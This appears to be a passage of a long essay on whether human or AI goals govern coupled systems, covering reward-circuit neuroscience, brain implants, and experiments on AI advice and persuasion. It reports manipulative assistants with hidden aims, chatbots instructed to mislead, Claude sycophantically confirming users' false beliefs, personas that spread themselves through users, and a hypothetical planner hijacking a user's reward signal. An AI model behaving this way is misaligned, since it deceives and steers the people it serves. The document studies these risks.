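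Removing the signal has the opposite effect. *Plasticity of the Melanocortin System* describes experiments in which adult mice stopped eating and starved to death after researchers destroyed their AgRP neurons.

These experiments come close to the counterfactual test, because changing one small signal while leaving the rest of the brain alone changes what the mouse pursues. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* notes that stimulated animals also search for food, so the signal does more than trigger chewing. The AgRP neurons don't encode where the food is, so the rest of the brain has to work out how to get it.

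However, even this simple circuit responds to what the animal perceives as well as driving its behaviour. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* points out that AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry animal sees or smells food, often before its first bite. The paper proposes that the neurons send a long-lasting signal that keeps the animal eating after they have gone quiet.

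### When reward loses touch with need

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the place where it had received electrical stimulation deep in its brain. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* recounts that when experimenters then let the rat trigger the current itself, the rat worked for it energetically and persistently. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some spent so much of the hour on stimulation that they starved. These rats pursued a reward signal that normally indicates something an animal needs, even though in this case it did not.

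Later experiments suggest that self-starvation happens only under some conditions. In *Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation*, rats received continuous stimulation of a major reward pathway for up to six weeks. They lost weight at first, but the loss levelled off within three weeks and they then gained weight. The paper says this refutes the idea that such stimulation overrides the need to eat. But the current was always on, so the rats never had to choose between it and food. McMurray, Conway and Roitman (2017), in *Brain Stimulation Reward Supports More Consistent and Accurate Rodent Decision-Making*, gave rats a choice between stimulation and sugar pellets. The rats either preferred sugar or had no clear preference.

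The current may not feel particularly good. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* argues that such electrodes probably produced more "wanting" than "liking". Rats that received free stimulation would suddenly start to eat, drink or mate. Psychiatric patients with similar electrodes felt sudden urges to drink or have sex, and pressed buttons to deliver the stimulation themselves.

In 1986 Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her thalamus for chronic pain. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged a relative to limit her access to the device, then soon demanded it back. It isn't obvious which of these conflicting requests expressed her own goals.

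Drugs can disturb the same system in far more people. Some patients with Parkinson's disease take dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine. In *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (2010), Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, buying and sexual behaviour, and for binge eating. At least one of these affected 17.1% of the patients taking dopamine agonists and 6.9% of those not taking them. About 5% of all the patients had a gambling problem.

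The researchers picked patients at random from scheduled clinic visits, and a manufacturer supported the work, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. They did not assign the drugs at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A later European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, found most such behaviours more common in people taking the drugs than in people who had stopped, as one would expect if the drugs were responsible. It counted a wider range of behaviours, such as excessive hobbies, and about 45% of patients reported at least one.

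If the drugs caused the whole difference in the 2010 study, they gave a compulsion to about one in ten of the patients who took them, while 83% of those patients had none of the four compulsions. So the drugs can change what a person pursues, but they usually don't control it. They also don't specify the object of a compulsion. What a patient has learned to find exciting presumably helps determine whether the new drive leads to gambling or shopping.

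### Contraception and hunger strikes

Musk cites contraception as evidence that the limbic system is in charge, but it can equally serve as evidence against him. Sexual desire evolved because it led to offspring, and people used the cortex to work out how to satisfy the desire while preventing the offspring. An AI that served people the way the cortex serves the limbic system here might keep them feeling satisfied without doing them much good.

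Hunger strikes are a more direct problem for his view. In 1981 ten republican prisoners in Northern Ireland starved themselves to death in a dispute over whether the government would treat them as political prisoners. Bobby Sands, the first to die, lived 66 days without food. He refused to eat even though his hypothalamus was presumably signalling hunger for much of that time.

Hunger strikes are compatible with Byrnes's account, because he counts loyalty, status-seeking and a sense of fairness among the drives that the steering subsystem supplies. A hunger striker may be acting on some of these drives against hunger. According to a summary of his updated series, *New version of intro to brain like agi safety*, Byrnes holds that all human motivation, including concern for others, ultimately comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem.

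But one can explain any behaviour this way by naming a suitable drive, much as Armstrong and Mindermann could fit any reward function to any behaviour. Experiments can support the claim only where researchers know which cells to stimulate, as they do for hunger but not for a prisoner's loyalty to his comrades. Brain injuries provide some further support. *Alignment as Neural Integration* describes patients with damage to a region of the frontal lobe that combines emotional signals with reasoning. They can still analyse their options but make disastrous decisions because they can't weigh how much each outcome matters.

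On this evidence, the simpler circuits strongly affect what seems worth pursuing, and learned ideas determine what people aim at and can set one drive against another. Both parts govern to some extent, which is a weaker claim than Musk's but still contradicts the idea that the cleverest part must have sole control.

### Would an AI be like a second cortex?

niplav calls the comparison with the limbic system "leaky", because the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own. When someone who has work to do feels like putting it off, the simpler part of the brain is the one making trouble. In a conflict with an AI, the cleverer part would be the one that wanted something else, and nothing in the brain shows how that would turn out.

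In Byrnes's account, the cortex starts life untrained and the steering subsystem rewards it from then on, so it has no independent aims. An AI planner's manufacturer would already have trained it, and might have rewarded it for something quite different. Byrnes's example is a drive to increase a company's bank balance. He also mentions a drive to do whatever a human supervisor wants, but says nobody knows how to build one.

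Engineers could try to copy the brain's arrangement by taking the AI's reward from the user's brain. niplav describes a version in which the AI presents possible outcomes, an implant conveys how desirable the person finds each one, and the AI pursues those with the highest ratings. But niplav doubts that the brain stores people's ultimate goals separately from the means to them, in a form that an AI could use.

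Routtenberg and Lindy's rats suggest another difficulty. If the music teacher's planner were rewarded according to a signal in her brain and could also write to her brain, it could get the highest reward by producing the signal directly. She would then feel pleased with whatever the planner did, and the planner could use the same control point to influence what the rest of her brain pursued.

Musk himself seems to think this circuit is easy to exploit. Futurism reports a later post in which he wrote that AI is "obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system", gaming slang for defeating it with a single blow. He was apparently joking in part, since he then predicted that AI would raise the birth rate. But if he meant it, he expects AI to overwhelm the layer that is supposed to keep people in charge.

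The brain's parts also share a body. A reader commenting on *Alignment as Neural Integration* points out that neither the cortex nor the older circuits can live without the other, whereas a superintelligent AI might run a civilisation with no people in it. A cortex that ignored hunger for long enough would die along with the hypothalamus, but the planner's software could keep running for decades after the teacher's death. Hunger strikes show that sharing a body doesn't prevent every conflict, but it gave evolution a reason to keep the cortex and the older circuits working together.

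### Steering a rat by its rewards

In *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (2002), Talwar, Chapin and colleagues tested how much an outside party could do with access to a reward circuit. They implanted five rats with electrodes in a reward pathway and in the cortical areas that receive signals from the left and right whiskers. A pulse to one whisker area presumably felt like a touch on those whiskers. When the rat turned toward that side, the operator stimulated the reward pathway. Further reward pulses kept the rat moving forward.

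After training, an operator with a laptop could guide the rats from up to 500 metres away. The rats ran along ledges, climbed trees, searched piles of rubble, and crossed brightly lit open spaces that rats normally avoid. The operator only had to send "left", "right" and "good", and the rat worked out where to put its feet, just as a stung cockroach controls its own legs when a wasp leads it to the wasp's nest.

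By the counterfactual test, the operator's goals governed the route, since the rat would have gone somewhere else if the operator had chosen a different destination. The rat's own goals governed only its pursuit of the next reward, which it got. This is probably the closest experimental parallel to what a planner with write access might do to a person, but unlike a person, the rats had no plans for the day and couldn't question why they wanted to turn left.

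### Deep brain stimulation in trials and in single patients

Controlled trials of deep brain stimulation can show whether the current causes a change, but they usually measure symptoms rather than what patients want from life.

Obsessive-compulsive disorder is a partial exception, because its symptoms include urges that patients would rather not have. In 2010 Denys and colleagues published a trial of electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system. Sixteen patients took part, and most of them spent two weeks with the current on and two weeks with it off, without knowing which was which. Their symptoms were about a quarter less severe with it on. The current weakened certain urges, as the patients had hoped when they agreed to surgery.

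Mood has been harder to control. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) implanted electrodes in 90 people with severe depression and left the current off in a third of them. After six months, 20% of those with the current on had improved substantially, compared with 17% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. A future implant might change the teacher's feelings about living in the city, but stimulation in this trial did not reliably relieve depression.

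In a randomised trial of 251 patients with Parkinson's disease, compulsive and other reward-seeking behaviours became less common over two years among patients given brain stimulation and more common among those on medication alone (Lhommée et al., 2018). These results counter the impression given by doctors' reports of individual patients who became reckless after stimulation. Stimulation had allowed patients to take less of their dopamine drugs. Both groups knew which treatment they were getting, which may have affected what they reported.

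Single cases can show changes that no trial was designed to detect. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch man of about 60 whose electrodes were treating his obsessive-compulsive disorder. He had never cared much about music and mostly listened to Dutch songs, the Beatles and the Rolling Stones. Some months after the operation he heard Johnny Cash on the radio, and from then on he listened to almost nothing else. Whenever the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. The repeated switching makes it more likely that the current was responsible, but he usually knew about the earlier switches, and nobody ran a blind test. His doctors were not trying to change his taste in music and the device was not designed to, so a change in a person's tastes need not serve anyone's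 goals.

Leentjens and colleagues reported another, more troubling Dutch case in 2004. With his stimulator on, a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease could move but was manic and ran up serious debts. With it off, he was rational but bedridden. His doctors switched it off and asked him what he wanted. He chose to have it on and to live in a psychiatric hospital. The doctors had to decide whether to go by his wishes with the stimulator on or off, and that choice gave them some control over the outcome before he answered.

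In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), the philosopher Frédéric Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed 17 people about such changes after stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Some felt estranged from the person they had become, while others felt that the treatment had restored a self the disease had taken away. Interviews can show how patients understand a change, but they can't separate the effects of the current from those of the illness, altered medication, or suddenly being able to walk. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) warned that a large ethical literature on personality change after stimulation rests on very few first-hand studies.

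### An implant that only gave advice

An implant that only records brain activity can still change how someone lives. In *Prediction of seizure likelihood with a long-term, implanted seizure advisory system* (2013), Cook and colleagues gave 15 Australians with severe epilepsy an implant that recorded activity from the surface of the brain. Software estimated the risk of a seizure and sent it to a handheld unit, which showed a red light for high risk, white for moderate and blue for low. The researchers switched on the advice for patients in whom the system worked well enough, and estimated that the red light would precede 65% to 100% of these patients' seizures.

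Gilbert and colleagues interviewed six of these patients for *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2019). One woman, who had lived with unpredictable seizures for most of her life, came to feel that the device was part of her. Its warnings let her take medication in time, leave the house alone and trust her own judgement. The constant signals made another patient feel that she had lost control, and she became depressed.

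The device had no goal for how either woman spent her day. If one had wanted to swim and the other to stay in bed, the same light would have helped both do so safely. By the counterfactual test, the first woman's goals governed, probably more fully than before, because she could now act on them. The second woman had much the same equipment but felt less in charge. A device can therefore leave a person's goals in control and still distress her. Six interviews are too few to show which reaction is more common.

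The company that made the implant then ran out of money, and the trial ended. The woman who had bonded with her device wanted to keep it. She and her husband tried to buy it, but she eventually had to have it removed. In *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), Gilbert, Ienca and Cook report that she grieved for it and felt she had lost part of herself. They ask whether removing such a device against someone's wishes could violate their human rights.

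Her goals had governed what she did with the advice, but they had no influence over whether the joined system continued to exist. That depended on the company's investors, who didn't need to have any goals for her. The teacher could end up in the same position even if her planner acted faithfully on her goals for ten years, because its manufacturer could still go bankrupt.

### A copilot for the brain

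The closest thing so far to a person sharing control with an AI through a brain interface is an experiment from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) tested a cap of electrodes on three healthy people and one man with paralysis. One program decoded the movement each person was trying to make, and a second, the copilot, adjusted that movement towards what the person seemed to be aiming for, much as the shared wheelchair does.

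In one task, participants moved a cursor to targets on a screen. With the copilot, the paralysed man hit targets at 3.9 times his unaided rate. In another task, he used a robotic arm to move four blocks to new positions, and the copilot located the blocks using a camera. He finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't complete the task without it.

The researchers told the participant which target to move the cursor to, and the copilot had to infer the target from his brain signals and the layout of the task. When the assigned target changed, the cursor's final position changed too, so the participant's intention governed the result even though the copilot did much of the steering. This was a controlled comparison, with the copilot on and off, but the most striking figures come from one person.

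It also tested a very limited kind of goal. Nobody asked the man whether he wanted to move blocks. The copilot's designers had given it a short list of things a user might be trying to do, and it might have worked against a person who wanted something else. This hardly matters when the options are a few targets on a screen, but if a planner had to guess what the teacher wanted from the next ten years, whoever wrote the list would have a good deal of control.

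The copilot couldn't write to anyone's brain, and an experiment with one that could would be hard to justify. *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, from the MIT Media Lab, simulates one instead, with a language model in place of the human. A second system, the "AI-Symbiont", reads and alters the model's internal activity. Alterations that suited the task improved the model's performance, but unsuitable ones reduced it by a larger amount. A language model is a poor substitute for a person, and the simulation measured task performance, so it doesn't show whether a person under the same influence would notice that her goals had changed.

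## Controlled experiments on people who rely on AI advice

A person and a chatbot are only loosely coupled, but researchers can randomly assign people to different chatbots and compare the results. Some experiments varied whether the chatbot's answers were right, and others varied its goal. Varying the goal comes closer to the counterfactual test.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested for cognitive surrender, which means accepting an AI's output with little scrutiny. They gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

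Participants could consult a chatbot about each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently explain the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Across the three experiments, 1,372 participants made 9,593 puzzle attempts.

In the first experiment, people with access to the chatbot used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it was wrong, those who had consulted it gave its answer 79.8% of the time. Some accounts of this research say 80% and others 73%. The lower figure combines all three experiments, which differed in their conditions:

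| Experiment and condition | Wrong answers followed after consulting the chatbot |
|---|---|
| First, no time limit or bonus | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third, no bonus or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 57.7% |
| All three combined | 73.2% |

People without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles in the first experiment. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

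The 79.8% exaggerates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, and people working alone missed more than half of the puzzles, so many of those who followed it would probably have made the same mistake anyway. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure. People consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it affected only those who consulted it, it cost them a correct answer in about

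14.3/52.8 = 27%

of cases.

The time limit made people less accurate with or without AI but hardly changed how often they followed wrong advice. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery ticket for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, about twice as often as the other participants, but still followed it in most cases.

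In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still admit ignorance when they can ask an AI. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that their language model nearly always got wrong, so the results show how people react to bad advice, not how often AI gives it. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Displaying the advice automatically had much the same effect. When no money was at stake, access to AI cut correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right without it.

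Financial incentives helped a little. In Study 3, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and saw a reminder of this with every question. Without AI, these people answered 27% of the questions correctly, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, for an average loss of half a cent per question. With AI, they answered 16% correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, for an average loss of 6 cents per question, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

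### When deferring serves one's own goals

Following an AI without checking its answers can still be sensible. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, if the chatbot was right on a fraction r of the puzzles, people with access to it could expect to solve

71.0r + 31.5(1 − r)

percent of them. This exceeds the 45.8% that people managed alone whenever r is above 0.36. With a chatbot that was right half the time, people would solve about 51%. So even a very unreliable chatbot helped them on average, though their confidence rose by more than their accuracy. (The calculation assumes that people would treat a better or worse chatbot the same way.) Shaw and Nave themselves write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system may be the best policy.

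People can also follow a wrong answer without serving someone else's goal. Suppose the music teacher's planner sends her to a clinic that closed last month. Her wish to see a doctor still determined where she went, and the mistake benefited nobody. If the planner instead sends her to a mediocre clinic because the clinic pays the planner's manufacturer for referrals, the manufacturer's goals have partly governed her choice. She might find it hard to tell which kind of planner she has.

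Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people have trouble telling whether an AI is making honest mistakes or has been instructed to mislead them. Participants discussed five questions with an AI that argued for assigned answers. After working with an AI that had been wrong in the first four conversations, they correctly reported that it made many errors. But on a seven-point scale, they rated honest mistakes (5.7) about as likely an explanation as instructions to mislead them (5.9). The AI had been instructed to mislead them, and it could have answered the questions correctly without those instructions.

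### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) came close to running the counterfactual test. They asked 233 people to imagine being a user with a particular request, and gave them one good option and three harmful ones. For a user who wanted an affordable fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap tracker that might not exist, one over budget, and one that required a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

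A neutral assistant tried to benefit the user. A second assistant had a secret scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the participant came to favour one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good one. In purchase decisions, participants switched to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second assistant and 28% with the neutral one (the paper's abstract gives 62% and 36%). For personal problems, such as a conflict with a friend, the figures were 42% and 13%. The hidden aim therefore changed the outcome in roughly three out of ten cases.

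Giving the manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made it no more effective overall, but may have made the manipulation easier to spot. Among participants making purchases, 29% of those whose assistant had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked directly about one, compared with 13% of those with the simpler manipulative assistant. Large majorities found each assistant helpful.

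The request stayed the same and only the assistant's aim changed, so by the counterfactual test that aim partly governed what people chose. But it affected their choice of means rather than the goal, since the imaginary user still wanted an affordable tracker. The participants also had no money at stake and hadn't chosen the goal. They might have examined a subscription more carefully if they were paying for it.

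### Writing assistants with opinions

Other experiments measured whether an AI could change people's own views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to argue for one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed both in the post and in a survey afterwards.

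In two experiments reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an assistant that suggested biased completions for their sentences. The attitudes of people who had the assistant moved towards its position. The same suggestions had less influence when people only read them as ordinary text, so part of the effect came from people working the suggestions into their own writing. Warning people about the bias, either before they wrote or right after, did not reduce the effect. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, most participants completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them.

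*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this influence works. People who write with an AI shift from searching their memories for ideas to evaluating and elaborating on the AI's suggestions. They can still reject any suggestion, but the AI helps determine what they consider, much as the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model determines what the judge learns. If the teacher thought through every decision with her planner, she might come to treat its concerns about hospitals as her own because she had so often put them into words.

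### Large persuasion trials

Opinions about policy come closer to goals, because they express what people want their government to do. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in the UK took part in experiments on 707 political issues. Language models tried to persuade them of an assigned position in conversations averaging nine minutes. The conversations moved people about 9 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no such conversation. The most persuasive combination of methods moved them by an estimated 16 points.

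Differences in the final stage of training affected this influence more than greater capability did. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, which OpenAI had trained differently in the final stage, differed by 3.5 points. Giving a model information about the person added less than a point. The models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to rely on facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise.

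Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had since received extra coaching. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. A conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI could affect what people did with their money as well as the opinions they expressed, at least when the sum was small.

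Strong existing preferences may be harder to move. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris for about six minutes and moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

Most of the influence faded. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 trials, the AI's effect on people the researchers contacted again had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

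### Who resisted and when

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who trusted AI more followed wrong advice more often. Those who enjoyed thinking hard, or did well on a short intelligence test, resisted it better. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoyed thinking hard were the least persuadable, and that participants were harder to sway when they were confident in their original answer. In Sabour and colleagues' study, people kept a good initial choice more often with personal problems than when shopping, perhaps because they felt they knew more about friendship than about products such as fitness trackers.

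Shaw and Nave combined bonuses with feedback, so their results can't show which helped. Other experiments suggest that feedback matters more. In Marcoccia and colleagues' studies, bonuses alone improved people's answers only slightly. Jones and colleagues told some participants the correct answer after each conversation, without paying them for accuracy. These participants came to trust a consistently accurate AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the accurate AI persuaded people 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%.

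Feedback may therefore protect people much better than a general warning, but it requires someone to know the right answer and supply it soon enough. The teacher can find out tomorrow whether a clinic is open, but she can't get the same feedback on a decision to move to the city, because she will never see the life she would have had near her sister.

### Minutes in a study and years with a planner

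Shaw told PsyPost, in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, that the puzzle experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. The persuasion trials also paid people to have conversations they might otherwise avoid, which would not be a problem for a planner that accompanied the teacher all day.

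A planner could also repeat itself. Suppose that one conversation moves a person's opinion by 10 points, that 40% of the effect remains a month later, and that every further conversation adds another 10 points. With one conversation a month, the total effect levels off at

10/(1 − 0.4) ≈ 17 points.

With one conversation a day and the same rate of fading, the effect would level off at more than 300 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Later conversations would have to add much less than the first, but these experiments don't show how much less. So an effect that fades within months after one conversation could still be large for someone who talks to the same AI every day.

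Time could also help the teacher. Over several years she might catch the planner in a contradiction, notice that its advice always leads to the same hospital group, or hear from her sister that she has changed. Participants who spent an hour with an unfamiliar chatbot had little chance of any of this. Studies of real chat logs can follow people for longer, but they usually lack a control group.

Every persuasion trial measured the AI's influence by comparing people it had tried to persuade with people it hadn't. If most people had used planners for years, those without one would probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so comparing the two groups would be a much weaker measure of the AI's influence.

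## Observations of AI assistants in everyday use

The people in these experiments solved someone else's puzzles or shopped for an imaginary user, whereas everyday users bring their own problems to an AI and have to live with the results. Records of everyday use can therefore cover decisions that matter to the people making them, but these records lack the experiments' random assignment.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

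*Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma and three colleagues, was the first large study of whether everyday chatbot use weakens people's control over their own lives. Two of the four worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study used a random sample of about 1.5 million conversations from the consumer version of Claude during one week in December 2025.

In their terms, a person is *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose a developer wants to clear a forest near her home. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which distorts a belief. It could pressure her into ranking jobs above wildlife when that isn't her real view, which distorts a value judgement. Or it could write a public comment for her that misstates her view, which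 distorts an action. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars is not disempowered. Someone who defers to good advice isn't disempowered either.

This definition covers any shift away from a person's own values, including one caused by a chatbot's honest mistake, while the counterfactual test covers only shifts caused by the AI's goals.

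One Claude model discarded conversations that had no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and left 110,233. A more capable Claude model then rated each of these from "none" to "severe" for all three kinds of distortion. A severe case might involve Claude confirming a delusion about a government plot, a user who trusted only Claude's ethical guidance, or a user who handed over decisions in many areas of life. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

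| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases were rare, but a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases involving beliefs alone. Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion (nearer 9.5% in Anthropic's summary). The figure was about 5% for health and for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which accounted for about 40% of all conversations.

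More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a conversation that a person rated moderate would count as a match even if Claude rated it severe. Even a low error rate matters when severe cases are rare. If Claude wrongly rated one in 200 of the 110,233 conversations as severe for beliefs, about 550 of the roughly 1,140 severe cases would be mistakes. The first model also probably discarded about 12% of the moderate and severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

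### Potential and proven harm

The table shows how often a conversation *could* have disempowered someone. A transcript seldom shows what a person valued beforehand or did afterwards, so Sharma and colleagues looked for conditions that make harm possible. They compare this to a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could misuse that position, whether or not she actually does.

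The researchers also searched for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In 0.018%, users appeared to have taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no confirmed cases of harm to users' value judgements.

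Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower limit, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot. But regret doesn't prove that the AI caused the outcome. Someone who regrets sending a former partner a message the AI wrote might also have regretted the one he would have written himself.

When Claude told users whether they were wrong, what to do or what to write, they had mostly asked it to, and they rarely objected to the answer. A few asked whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic's summary concludes that people were voluntarily giving up their judgement and that Claude went along with it.

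Claude most often contributed to users' beliefs by agreeing with them. A user would describe a suspicion, Claude would confirm it, and the user would build on the confirmation. If Claude agreed with a man that his brother was spying on him, it would probably have agreed just as readily had he suspected his boss. His own suspicion determined what he came to believe, while Claude's tendency to agree determined whether anything checked it. Claude was like a wheelchair that exaggerates every push on the joystick, which is a different danger from a planner with its own destination.

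Signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one conversation in 300. The potential for distortion was more common in these conversations, and in those where users were attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. This doesn't show that Claude made anyone dependent, since people who are already struggling to make decisions have more reason to ask for help.

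### What users rate highly

Sharma and colleagues studied trends using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited time. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025. The share also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people discussed can't fully explain the increase.

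The rise came at about the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and people may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or better models may have made fewer simple mistakes. If fewer people then rated conversations to complain about wrong answers, emotional conversations would make up a larger share of rated conversations even if they had not become more common.

Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than the average conversation. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI on such ratings would therefore learn only about the harm that users notice.

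Sharma and colleagues tested whether a *preference model*, which is used in training to predict what people will like, would reward such behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts likely to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and had the preference model choose among the answers. When it had more answers to choose from, the share of its choices that were disempowering didn't change much. So this preference model didn't push Claude towards taking over people's decisions, but training with it wouldn't reliably stop Claude from doing so.

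### Personas that users spread

Some users do far more for a chatbot than follow its advice. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes people, mostly users of OpenAI's GPT-4o, who believed they had awakened a conscious being. Each was talking to a *persona*, a character that the language model plays. From about April 2025, these users posted their personas' manifestos, often about spirals and AI consciousness, on Reddit and stopped posting about their earlier interests. Many shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas for other people. Some also saved "spores", descriptions that could restore a particular persona later or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer ChatGPT 5, and about half worked.

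Lopez regards most of these personas as parasites because they reinforce their users' false beliefs while the users help them spread. Like biological parasites, they can do this without intending to.

Lopez found the cases by manually searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. This method can show that the pattern exists but not how common it is, because people who have ordinary conversations with a chatbot have no reason to post about them. Lopez also lists apparent risk factors, including heavy cannabis use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but had no comparison group of similar people who used the same chatbot without awakening a persona.

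The most plausible goal for a persona is to continue existing, through more conversations, more copies, or a place in the training data of future models. To apply the counterfactual test, a researcher would have to change what helped the persona spread and see whether the persona then encouraged different behaviour. Nobody seems to have done this. Lopez's main evidence that personas have real aims is that users with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. But most of them used the same model, which could easily produce similar text for people who asked similar questions. Lopez also noticed that the few personas that rejected the spiral ideas seemed to be copying their users' views.

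Training for approval could explain much of this. A model that has learned to please people will tend to tell a user who hopes it is conscious that it is. In April 2025, ChatGPT also became able to remember earlier chats, which would help a character persist.

The users' own wishes could explain much of the rest. A commenter on Lopez's post argued that anyone who believed a conscious being was in trouble might well publish strange texts on its behalf out of misguided altruism. Lopez replied that a willing host can still have a parasite, since an infected ant might feel happy too. Lopez's best guess is that most personas spread without a plan and are not malicious.

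*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison with parasites would predict. One possible prediction is that seeds should become better at getting people to repost them as users copy and alter them, even if people enjoy the results no more than before. If seeds spread only to the extent that people like what they produce, there is less need to suppose that the personas have interests of their own.

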